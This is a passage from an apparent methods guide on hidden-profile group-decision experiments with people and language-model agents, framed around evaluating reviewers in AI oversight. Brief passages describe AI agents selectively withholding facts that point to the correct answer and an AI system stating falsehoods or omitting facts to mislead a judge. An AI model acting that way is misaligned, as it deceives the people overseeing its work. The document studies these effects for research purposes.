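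Some of these successes may have been luck. If a case has three suspects, a group that guesses blindly will be right a third of the time. Let *s* be the share of groups that really solve it, and suppose the rest guess. The observed success rate is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/3

A rate of 67 per cent would mean that about half the groups had solved the case, and 35 per cent would mean that only about 2 or 3 per cent had. But this formula assumes blind guessing. Misleading clues draw groups towards the wrong suspects, so fewer would be right by luck and the true share of solvers would be higher than the formula suggests. An experimenter can reduce the problem by adding suspects or by asking groups to say which clue clears each innocent person.

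In their discussions, the groups that expected a solution also focused more on the critical clues than the groups asked for their best judgement. This is probably because a group asked for its best judgement can stop once one suspect looks guiltier than the rest, whereas a group that expects a proof has to explain every clue that does not fit. In the dealer's case, two members could settle on Hart as the most likely killer and treat the hospital visit as a minor difficulty, but if they believed that the evidence pointed to exactly one person, they would have to explain the visit.

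Stewart and Stasser (1998), in *The Sampling of Critical, Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups*, added a member who had all the clues to groups of four, in which the other three held the critical clues between them. When the instructions led the group to think the mystery had a provable answer, the informed member increased discussion of the critical clues. When the instructions led it to think the clues might be insufficient, discussion of those clues did not increase, but groups with an informed member were still more likely to name the right suspect. Perhaps it helped to have someone who supported that suspect from the start. Researchers who recorded only the final answer would have missed that the informed member helped in different ways under the two instructions.

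An experimenter should therefore treat the instructions as part of the task and publish their exact wording. If one laboratory tells groups that the mystery has a solution and another does not, they may get very different results from identical clues and wrongly attribute the difference to the participants. In AI oversight, a reviewer seldom knows whether the evidence is enough to settle the question, so instructions that don't promise a solution are often more realistic. Results from groups that were promised one will probably overstate how well such reviewers do.

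### Friends and strangers

The same mystery can favour different groups depending on how the experimenter distributes the clues. In *Group Composition and Decision Making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and colleagues (1996) gave Stasser and Stewart's mystery to groups of three. Each group consisted of three people who knew one another, two who did and a stranger, or three strangers. Either all the members had the same information, or each had several clues that nobody else had.

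When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to find the culprit. When critical clues were unshared, groups with at least two members who knew each other did better. Gruenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that strangers tended to combine their opinions, while people who knew one another tended to pool information.

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that combining opinions helps when each member is likely to be right and hurts when misleading clues make most of them wrong. So an experimenter might conclude that strangers are better at solving the mystery after using only the fully shared version, or the opposite after using only the unshared version.

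Loyd and colleagues found that even a trivial social difference can affect the result. They gave women students identical information about the four-suspect case, then paired students who had chosen different suspects. Each student wore a red or blue T-shirt, assigned at random. Pairs wearing different colours found the culprit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for pairs wearing the same colour. Students in mixed pairs also wrote more thorough arguments before they met, apparently because they worried less about getting along with their partner. The comparison involved only 32 pairs, so the true difference could be much smaller.

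Both results are good reasons to record who already knows whom, and to avoid recruiting friends for one condition and strangers for another. Neither shows that a panel of reviewers should consist of friends, or of people who feel different from one another.

### Doctors who each know part of a patient's story

Medical teams face this task when a patient mentions one symptom to a student and another to a senior doctor. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two invented cases, each with some shared and some unshared facts about the patient. As in other experiments on groups, the teams were more likely to mention shared facts than unshared ones, and they also mentioned them earlier. Team leaders repeated far more information than the other members did, and they repeated unshared facts steadily more often as the discussion went on.

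A second paper by Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), also called *Diagnosing groups*, found that diagnostic accuracy improved when teams brought out unshared facts, but not when they brought out shared ones. Repeating either kind of fact affected the bias in the diagnoses but not their accuracy.

Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, made the task more realistic. Each of their 24 teams had a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern (a doctor just out of medical school) and a third-year medical student. Before meeting, each member watched a different version of a filmed interview with an actor playing the patient. In half the cases, a fact crucial to the correct diagnosis appeared in only one version. For example, all three films might mention fever, headache and aching muscles, which suggest flu, but only one might include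 the patient's remark about a recent trip to a region with malaria. Teams misdiagnosed these cases significantly more often than the control cases.

A diagnosis is harder to prove than the solution to a murder mystery. The team has no complete list of possible diseases, so it must think of the right one before it can consider the evidence for it. A symptom usually makes a disease more or less likely without ruling it out. The only student who heard about the trip may not realise that it matters, and so might not mention it even in a team that is eager to share. This makes diagnosis a useful model for reviewing specialist work, where people may also hold a decisive detail without recognising it. But the answer key depends on medical opinion, so the experimenter should check that independent doctors who see the whole case reach the intended diagnosis.

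### Common faults in the clues

A single clue can give the answer away. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) describes a murder mystery for simulated characters run by AI. In the simpler version, a character called Dmitri sees the culprit leave with a bloody knife. In the harder version, Dmitri only sees him leave the hotel in a rush late at night, and the characters were worse at naming him. The simpler version hardly tests whether members can combine what they know, because the group needs little more than for Dmitri to report what he saw.

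Other clues work only if readers make an assumption that the author never stated. In the dealer's case, Lowe could have copied the spare key before handing it to the lawyer. A careful member who raises this possibility is reasoning well but could steer the group away from the intended answer. The author can fix this by adding a shared fact, for instance that nobody can copy these keys.

The guesthouse mystery relies on several assumptions of this kind. One clue is that the murderer speaks a foreign language fluently. This suggests the professor's wife, who teaches Dutch, but it must also fit the daughter, and it does so only if readers infer that she learned German from her mother. In their notes on the clues, published as *Electronic Supplementary Material 2*, Stefanczyk and colleagues also acknowledge a mistake. The murderer says that the crime would not have happened but for Constance,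 which is the wife's name. This unintentionally helps to clear the wife, since a murderer would hardly speak of herself that way. Groups that failed still chose her more often than the owner, so the mistake probably had a limited effect.

Language can add an unintended clue too. The mystery had Polish participants, and Polish grammar often shows whether a noun or verb refers to a man or a woman. The instructions in *Electronic Supplementary Material 3* therefore warn players not to treat the grammatical forms as evidence about the murderer. Making all the suspects the same sex would be safer.

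The story alone may make one person look guilty. In the guesthouse case, the colleague has an obvious motive because the professor stole his fiancée years earlier. Before discussion, 44 per cent of all players suspected the colleague, as did 34 per cent of those whose clues were meant to suggest the owner. This didn't give away the answer, because the colleague was innocent. But if the most obvious suspect is guilty, groups can succeed without exchanging any clues. An experimenter can check for this by giving separate readers only the shared story and asking whom they suspect. Experienced readers of detective fiction may also suspect the character who seems least important, such as the daughter.

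Finally, participants may already know the case. Researchers have reused Stasser and Stewart's mystery for decades. Roberto (2012), for example, describes a study that took the mystery and its instructions from Stasser. Teachers use similar exercises, and some are free online, such as Hebrew College's *Group Crime Solving Activity* (2023), which has three suspects and a mix of shared and unshared facts. Changing the names may stop participants from looking up the answer, but anyone who has done the exercise before will probably recognise the plot.

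Published mysteries may be in an AI model's training data. Experimenters can check for this by giving the model the opening of the story, without the decisive clues, and asking who did it. If it names the right person far more often than human readers do, it may well have memorized the case.

An experimenter can avoid this by writing a new mystery, and AI models can now help. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) describes a method for generating them. But in these games one player is the murderer, who may share clues selectively to frame somebody else. A group could fail because the murderer misled it, even if the other players shared everything they knew. For a cooperative task, the experimenter would have to make every player a detective and check again that their combined clues leave only one suspect.

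## Using hidden profiles to compare ways of discussing

Experimenters can also use hidden profiles to test whether one way of running a meeting works better than another. They give every group the same facts, distributed in the same way, and vary only the rules of discussion. For example, half the groups might talk freely while the other half must list their facts before anyone names a favourite. If more of the groups that list their facts first find the best option, the rule probably helped.

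How large the improvement is depends on how well groups do with full information. Let *B* be the success rate in free discussion, *S* the rate under the new rule and *F* the rate in the full-information condition. The rule then closes this share of the gap:

(*S* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*)

If a discussion rule raises groups' success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, it closes the whole gap with fully informed groups when those groups succeed only 30 per cent of the time, but less than a quarter of the gap when they always succeed.

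Testing the rule on fully informed groups is also worthwhile. If they improve too, the rule must do more than help members pool their facts. Another useful check is a manifest profile, in which each member's own facts already favour the best option. A rule that makes groups distrust their first impressions might help with hidden profiles but do harm with manifest ones.

### Groups whose members disagree

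Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used their airline-pilot case to test whether disagreement helps. Students read their sheets and named a favourite among the four candidates. The researchers then put them into groups of three according to those preferences, and analysed 135 groups.

| Members' first preferences | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
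| Two prefer one wrong candidate, the third prefers another | 28% |
| Each prefers a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, the third prefers the best | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, the third prefers the best | 59% |
| Full information | 100% |

Groups in which nobody favoured the best candidate succeeded more often when members disagreed (12 of 46) than when they agreed (2 of 28). This closes about a fifth of the gap to groups with full information. The evidence is fairly weak (*p* = 0.044), and one more success among the groups that agreed would have made the difference non-significant. When one member favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups succeeded, which closes about three fifths of the gap. The researchers could not assign anyone to prefer the best candidate, so these lone supporters may have differed from other students in some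 relevant way.

The common decision schemes do not predict these results. Under these schemes, a group never chooses an option that no member preferred at the start. In a group of three, a lone supporter's option has at most a one-in-three chance of being chosen, unless that person can prove the answer, and no member's sheet contained such a proof. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the group assembles the proof during discussion, as members add their facts.

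Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. The members of one group that agreed all named the same favourite and stopped without mentioning any facts.

The researchers then looked at how much each group had said about the best candidate. Groups that agreed mentioned 46 per cent of the facts about that candidate. Groups that disagreed mentioned 58 per cent if nobody favoured the best candidate and 77 per cent if somebody did. When the researchers controlled for these differences and for how often groups repeated the facts, the benefit of disagreement almost disappeared (the standardised coefficient fell from 0.24 to 0.06). Disagreement therefore seems to have helped mainly by making groups discuss a candidate they would otherwise have neglected. But the effect may partly run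 the other way, because a group that is coming round to a candidate will talk about that candidate more.

The split version of the 1985 task had shown no such benefit, probably because few groups ended up with the intended preferences. The instructions may also have mattered. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told groups that one candidate was clearly the best, which gives people who disagree a reason to look for evidence instead of a compromise.

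*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2002) had already reported an apparent benefit of disagreement. Half of the groups succeeded when each of the three members favoured a different candidate, compared with 5 per cent when they split two to one and none when they agreed. But there were only three candidates, so when all three members disagreed, one of them must have favoured the best. The later experiment added a fourth candidate, so all three could disagree without any of them favouring the best.

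### Assigning somebody to disagree

Committees can seldom choose their members by opinion, so some appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group is about to choose. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested a related procedure with 28 groups of three. Each group worked on three hidden profiles and then a manifest profile. In half the groups, each member argued for an assigned option for three minutes, then members swapped options until everyone had argued for all three. Without the swaps, members would have had no reason to mention unshared facts against the option they were defending.

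The procedure brought out 60 per cent of the facts, compared with 53 per cent in free discussion, but did not significantly improve decisions. Across both conditions, groups solved 7 per cent of the hidden profiles and 89 per cent of the manifest profiles. They solved a hidden profile only when at least one member had preferred the best option from the start. When most or all members of a hidden-profile group initially preferred the same option, the group chose it 91 per cent of the time.

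Genuine disagreement may work better because people who really prefer another candidate still prefer that candidate after the exercise ends. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and Greitemeyer and colleagues had 14 groups in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. A fairer test would form groups by their members' real preferences and then appoint a devil's advocate in some of them. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey used this design in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, but they studied whether groups persist with a losing investment, which does not require members to pool scattered facts.

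### Expert roles, facts first and structured exchange

Groups can also make better decisions when members know who has which kind of information. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, found that publicly assigning expert roles improved decisions, but just warning members that their information differed did not reduce the focus on shared facts. In an experiment described by Social Science Space (2013), groups discussed unique facts much more thoroughly when most members knew beforehand who the expert was.

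The agreement version of the 1985 task shows how large an effect expert roles would need to have. In the earlier calculation, groups heard 76 per cent of the shared facts but only 30 per cent of the unshared ones, so B looked better than A. Suppose expert roles raise the proportion of unshared facts mentioned to *u* and leave the shared facts at 76 per cent. On the same scoring, A looks better when

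8*u* − 4 × 0.76 > 4 × 0.76 − 4*u*

This requires *u* to be above about 51 per cent, so the roles would have to make experts much more forthcoming. These groups also have an advantage that most committees lack, because the experimenter knows who has the unshared facts.

Asking groups to exchange facts before stating preferences has had mixed results. It raised success from 7 to 40 per cent in the experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt. But *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) describes three earlier studies in which similar instructions led groups to mention more facts. Two of these measured decision quality, and only one of them found an improvement.

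Klocke thought people might need to experience the problem before they would follow the advice. In one form of training, each member first completed a jigsaw of a house in red, green or yellow. The group then had to build a house from pieces in six colours, but only the pink pieces made a complete one, so everyone had to give up their first solution. The experimenter explained the parallel with group decisions and asked members to pool information before stating preferences. In another form, some jigsaw pieces were available to only one member, and the experimenter asked the group to concentrate on bringing up new information.

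Both forms led groups to mention more facts in the pilot-selection task, but neither significantly improved their decisions. Disagreement seemed to help only in groups without training, and even there the evidence was weak. With 30 groups spread over six conditions, the experiment could have detected only very large effects.

Klocke also found that groups decided better when their members gave more weight to facts that went against their first preferences. This doesn't show that the weighting improved the decisions, because Klocke measured it afterwards, partly by asking people whether new arguments had changed their minds. Members of a successful group would often have said yes because they had switched from a wrong candidate to the right one.

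Greitemeyer and colleagues report that moving to written discussion on computers also largely failed to reduce the focus on shared facts. According to Klocke, asking groups to rank all the options improved their decisions when they met face to face but not when they used computers.

A more elaborate procedure did better. In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan had 44 groups of four complete a business simulation about a film studio and gave some of them a combination of techniques to use. These groups shared more unique information and made significantly better decisions than the others. The study compared the whole package with no intervention, so it cannot show which technique was responsible.

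### AI facilitators

Large language models now make it cheap to give every group a facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues tested facilitators in a study of 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose a host city by text chat. Some groups had no help, and some saw a written reminder to share information. Others had a facilitator, either an extra participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose job was to encourage everyone to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons. The facilitators did not see the facts about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds and replied whenever a member addressed it.

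| | Every member contributed a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, perhaps because the AI often called on members by name, but they did not choose better. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but a substantial benefit from the AI is unlikely, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Many groups chose another city even though the facts they mentioned favoured the best one by the researchers' scoring. Groups' choices were more closely related to what they said about Myloria, the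 city that looked best on every member's sheet, than to what they said about the best city.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from AI facilitation. Their 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the conversation and, when it judged that this would help, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for a rival candidate. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private assistant. Of the 46 groups without AI, 15 succeeded (33 per cent), compared with 26 of 46 (57 per cent) for each form of AI.

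Several features made this task easier for an AI to help with. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. One member could see three of the best candidate's four, and so already favoured that candidate. The other two members could each see all three of a different rival's. If members reported only how many exceptional ratings their favourite had, the three candidates tied. One of the other two members could break the tie, because only that member knew that the best candidate was also exceptional in collaborations. This was not strictly a hidden profile, because one member started with the right answer. It most resembles the condition in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups succeeded 59 per cent of the time without any help.

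Participants also had to show they understood that the correct candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. The AI's summaries listed how many of these ratings each candidate had, so once members had shared their facts, a summary came close to stating the answer. The AI was not given the ratings, but its instructions named the topics on which members had private information. When its messages went to the whole group, it also had information on whom to ask about each topic, much as in a group with assigned expert roles.

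The scoring may have contributed too. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of those groups, the AI may have turned two correct votes into three without changing which candidate most members preferred.

Better disclosure explains only part of the result. When the AI addressed the whole group, members mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate on average, compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9, which was not significantly more than without AI, yet they succeeded as often as groups whose AI addressed everyone. Neither experiment on AI facilitators included a full-information condition, so they don't show how much of the possible improvement the AI achieved.

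*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a study of an AI devil's advocate. In interviews, a junior member who disagreed with the group said the AI made them feel less isolated, but the paper describes its effect on decisions as subtle. An AI that makes it easier to disagree could be valuable, but an experimenter would need a task with a known answer to find out whether it also improves judgement.

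### Facts that nobody has reason to doubt

Greitemeyer and colleagues assured participants that all the information was true, and Klocke told participants it came from reliable sources. Members of such groups may think a fact is unimportant, but they have no reason to suspect somebody made it up. A procedure can therefore succeed on a hidden profile just by getting people to say what they know.

A judge of AI systems has to decide which claims to believe. An AI system arguing for a wrong answer may state falsehoods or leave out facts that would expose them, so a rule that gets it to make more claims could make the judge's decision worse. Even for human groups, Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help when there is no decisive fact to bring out.

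An experimenter could test this by adding false claims to a hidden profile. In the pilot-selection case, one member's sheet might state that a candidate has flown 9,000 hours, while another member's copy of the logbook shows 900. The instructions would warn everyone that some statements may be wrong. Other groups would use the same discussion rule with a version containing only true statements. If the rule helps only in that version, it helps groups share information, but the experimenter would have no reason to expect it to improve their judgement of misleading arguments.

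## Running the tasks with language models as group members

Researchers now also give hidden profiles to groups made up only of AI agents. Each agent is a language model that receives some of the facts and exchanges messages with the others. Developers increasingly divide work among agents. For example, one might read network logs while another monitors hardware sensors. Researchers can use a task with a known answer to test whether the agents combine their information. Agents are also a tempting substitute for people, because an experimenter can run many groups without recruiting anybody.

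### Prompts, rounds and repeated runs

Each agent gets a prompt instead of an information sheet, describing the decision and listing the shared facts and that agent's unshared ones. The length of the discussion is set in rounds rather than minutes. In the hidden profile in *CollabSim* (2026), for example, agents vote at step 1, discuss during the middle steps and vote again at the last step. Nobody knows how many rounds correspond to a fifteen-minute conversation between people. The prompt stays available throughout, as if people had kept their sheets, which removes most of the forgetting that Lightle and colleagues found among students.

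Preferences can be easier to measure in agents than in people. Asking people what they prefer may commit them to an early choice, but an experimenter can question an agent in a separate call kept out of the discussion. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, questioned agents this way in every round. In one experiment they also replaced the agents' public answers with the majority's answer, and discussion then brought almost no improvement.

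Repeated runs cost little money, but they can't be treated as independent samples of people. Ten runs of one model on one task show how consistently that model handles that task, but they show little about other models or tasks. Mansuri and colleagues found that rounds of the same task were correlated, so treating them as independent made the margins of error too narrow. An experimenter usually learns more from adding tasks than from adding runs.

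### How HiddenBench works

HiddenBench, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a widely used set of 65 hidden profiles. The researchers wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates for the rest. GPT-4.1 agents then answered each candidate without discussion, in ten sessions where every agent had all the facts and ten where the facts were divided among them. The researchers kept the 57 candidates that the agents answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own.

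The 20 per cent limit is an average across agents, so a task can pass even if one agent's prompt is faulty. In a group of four, one agent could find the answer alone in eight sessions out of ten while the others never did, and the task would still pass. GPT-4.1 both wrote and tested the tasks, so meeting the 80 per cent limit shows only that the model could work out the answer it had built into them.

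Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When the facts were divided among agents, the agents were right after discussion 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents given all the facts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups and 98.1 per cent alone with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy. Models that did better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

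The researchers also gave groups of people the three tasks they had written, and each group chatted online for 15 minutes. Participants earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if their whole group was right.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but 31 per cent for GPT-4.1. People therefore made better use of the discussion, although they did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the information. The study did not test the 57 generated tasks on people, so it is unclear whether those tasks would mislead people.

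### Why the agents' groups failed

Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. In one version, the software attached all of an agent's facts to that agent's first message. In another, an extra agent acted as secretary and summarised what the others had disclosed in each round. A third version began with two rounds in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted.

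| Correct answers after discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Secretary | 24% | 71% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Forced disclosure | 93% | 98% |

The forced disclosure results are the strongest evidence that the agents' main problem was failing to share facts, because agents who couldn't reason from the facts would have stayed wrong even after seeing them all. The secretary's summaries could only repeat what somebody had already said. They helped GPT-4.1 little, which also suggests that its agents' main problem was failing to share facts. They helped Gemini much more, so Gemini's agents may also have overlooked facts that had been shared.

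This evidence has limits. GPT-4.1 could already solve most of these tasks when given all the facts, so the choice of tasks largely ruled out poor reasoning as a cause of that model's failures. Having agents disclose everything in the first round also leaves them no time to agree prematurely, so the test cannot show whether groups failed because agents did not share facts or because they agreed too early. The 18 tasks, or the settings used for them, also seem to have been unusually hard. Over all 65 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored about 34 per cent with ordinary discussion and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 per cent. The gain from 4 to 80 per cent is therefore probably larger than the procedure would produce across the whole benchmark.

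Asking agents to share information is much less effective than forcing them to. On the three tasks that people also tried, GPT-4.1 groups' scores rose from 23 to 37 per cent with a warning that members' information differed, and to 47 per cent with an instruction to share everything. This may be partly because agents were also told to keep each reply to one or two sentences. An agent that obeys has to choose which facts to mention, whereas forced disclosure removes that choice. Longer discussion did not help either, as GPT-4.1 groups scored lower after 20 rounds (13 per cent) than after 15 (23 per cent).

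Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51 per cent of the time in groups of three, 32 per cent in groups of four and 2 per cent in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes did different tasks, so some of the decline may reflect harder tasks. There were also only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

Adding one agent instructed to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent. An experimenter who generalised from either model to the other would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

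### A controller that decides who speaks next

The exchange-then-decide procedure is the same for every group, but Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested a controller that adapts to the conversation. After each message, every agent privately reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller combines these reports with estimates of how much the last message repeated and how much new evidence it added, then picks one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or bring in a quiet agent. Challenges and clarifications go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other requests go to the one that has spoken least.

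On HiddenBench, agents that took turns were right 26 per cent of the time, averaged over 12 models. With a controller that followed fixed rules, the figure was 83 per cent. Accuracy fell most when the controller lost the move that brings in quiet agents, which fits the view that the decisive facts usually go unmentioned.

*Consilience* also offers a statistical guarantee. The software tries out every available move from the same point in the conversation and gives each resulting state a score, *J*, which is lower when the group is more certain, agrees more and has heard more new evidence. The regret of a move is

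*J*(after this move) − *J*(after the best available move)

The researchers measure the regret of the controller's choices in *n* earlier discussions and set a limit at the *k*-th smallest value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. With 19 earlier discussions and *α* = 0.1, the limit is the 18th smallest value. If the new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's choice in a given round will be within the limit at least 90 per cent of the time. The software replaces any choice whose regret exceeds the limit.

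The guarantee doesn't ensure that the final answer is correct, because a group can become certain and agree on a wrong answer. It also covers only one round at a time. The check seems to have added little, since the fixed rules scored 82 per cent without it on the same 12 models. A facilitator of human groups could use the rules, but could not rewind a meeting to try four different questions.

Babu and colleagues report that the controlled groups beat agents with all the facts by 13 percentage points on average, but those fully informed agents answered without any discussion. To learn whether the controller does more than pool facts, an experimenter would have to let fully informed agents talk under the same controller. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, agents with all the facts were right only 37 per cent of the time, so a group's failure on those tasks is weaker evidence of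 poor sharing.

### Results with newer models

The models in the HiddenBench paper are now out of date, but some newer ones still have the problem. In the *Consilience* experiments, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 95 per cent of the time when it had all the facts, and 43 per cent of the time when the facts were divided among agents that took turns.

The strongest models appear to be much better at asking for information they lack. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, placed one model at a time in a team where a scripted teammate had the decisive fact but did not realise that it mattered. The model had to keep asking until the teammate revealed it. Flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tests, with individual models ranging from 74 per cent (Claude Fable 5.1) to 94 per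 cent (Gemini 4 Argon). Seven open-weight models averaged 30 per cent. In most failures, the model showed no sign of having noticed that information was missing.

Some of the tasks came from HiddenBench, but these figures are not comparable with its 30.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, and the scripted teammate revealed its fact when the model asked properly. A group of only flagship models might do better or worse.

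Mansuri and colleagues ran nine models, most of them recent, on HiddenBench and found large gains from discussion. They also built their own hidden profile, in which models that reason before answering tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the correct one. The older GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often but used it less well. When the researchers switched off or reduced reasoning, discussion helped more in all six models they tried.

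Their mathematical model describes a group in which most agents are wrong and a few are right. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*, and an agent that hides its view comes to adopt the majority's answer with probability *a*. Open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer at a net rate *γ*. The correct minority grows when (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, which means

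*c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover only if agents hide fewer than about 55 per cent of their disagreements. On HiddenBench, discussion helped less the further a group exceeded its own limit. But real groups recovered more often than the model predicted, because the model doesn't account for new facts, and the point of a hidden profile is to bring them out.

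A correct final answer can also hide mistakes. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) distributed facts about patients and disasters among agents and gave one agent false evidence. Groups answered correctly 64.7 per cent of the time, but identified the misleading agent only 14.3 per cent of the time. Their reconstructions of the facts scored 43.1 per cent. The correct answer often did not depend on the false claims, so the agents could reach it without noticing that those claims were false. Researchers who use such a task to study reviewers should therefore ask the reviewers which claims they believe as well as what they decide.

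### When agents can stand in for people

Groups of agents agree too readily to represent groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to recreate 100 online group discussions of the Wason card problem, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85 per cent of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode.

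Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, so that the model could not recall the famous solution, 99 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The agents also took part more evenly than the people. Agents almost always posted at least one message, whereas about a fifth of the people never did.

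People and agents may also respond differently once all the facts are shared. In Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, only a quarter of the people who had first chosen from a misleading list of facts picked the best candidate after receiving the rest. HiddenBench agents were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they were made to share their facts. The tasks differ, however. HiddenBench uses facts that rule out options, which are harder to discount than a candidate's merits, and its published prompts do not remind agents of their earlier vote. Still, a discussion rule that only brings out facts could work very well in tests with agents but help people much less. The AI facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested got people to mention more facts but did not improve their choices.

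Agents can replace people in a pilot meant to find faults in the materials. If an agent solves the task from one member's sheet alone, a clue probably reveals too much. If several models with all the facts choose an unintended answer, the experimenter should look for an ambiguity or an error in the key. Agents can also test the chat software and the scoring. But a task that works with agents may still fail with people. Only a pilot with people can show how often human groups will succeed, how long they need, or whether a discussion rule helps them.

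## Tasks in which the group must find a planted flaw

An experimenter can plant errors in some proofs, programs, research reports or arguments, mix them with sound ones, and ask a group whether anything is wrong and where. All the members usually read the same material, so the group's success depends on who notices the error and whether the others accept the objection.

The task needs sound items as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a group could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

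### How to plant a flaw

In the drug-trial report described earlier, 30 of 120 patients improved, which is 25 per cent, but the recommendation relied on a rate of 30 per cent. If a hospital adopts only drugs that help at least 28 per cent of patients, this error changes the decision. If the threshold were 20 per cent, the error would not change the decision, so a reviewer might notice it and reasonably not mention it. The experimenter could not then tell whether the reviewer had missed the error.

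The experimenter first chooses the type of error, such as a wrong calculation, a step in a proof that does not follow, or a program that fails when a list is empty. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested AI models that judge written reasoning about pictures. They planted false claims about what the picture shows separately from faulty inferences. People who are quick to spot bad arithmetic may be slow to notice a missing control group, so an experiment with only one type of error measures a narrow skill.

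A flaw's size and location affect how likely reviewers are to find it. They are more likely to question an improvement rate of 80 per cent than one of 30 per cent, and more likely to notice that two figures conflict if both are on the same page. The experimenter should record both size and location, and vary the location, because participants who find the first three errors in the final table will start looking there.

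Each item should contain only one error. A reviewer who has found one serious error has little reason to look for another, so if an item contains several, the number found partly measures persistence. A single change can also create several errors by accident. If the experimenter alters a percentage in the text but leaves the correct figure in a chart, the mismatch gives reviewers an extra chance to notice the error.

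Every flawed item needs an otherwise identical clean version. Half the participants see one version and half see the other, so differences in subject or length cannot explain the results. The false statement must also look as plausible as the true one. To check this, the experimenter can show separate readers the statement without the evidence against it, in this case the recommendation without the patient numbers. If they can tell which version is flawed, the wording gives the error away. Khanbayov and Kurban ran a similar check by withholding the pictures from five models. On one set of items, the models' success rate was at most 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and no result was reliably different from chance. In another set, the researchers twice found that the materials gave away the answer, and the second repair cut the usable items from 48 to 22.

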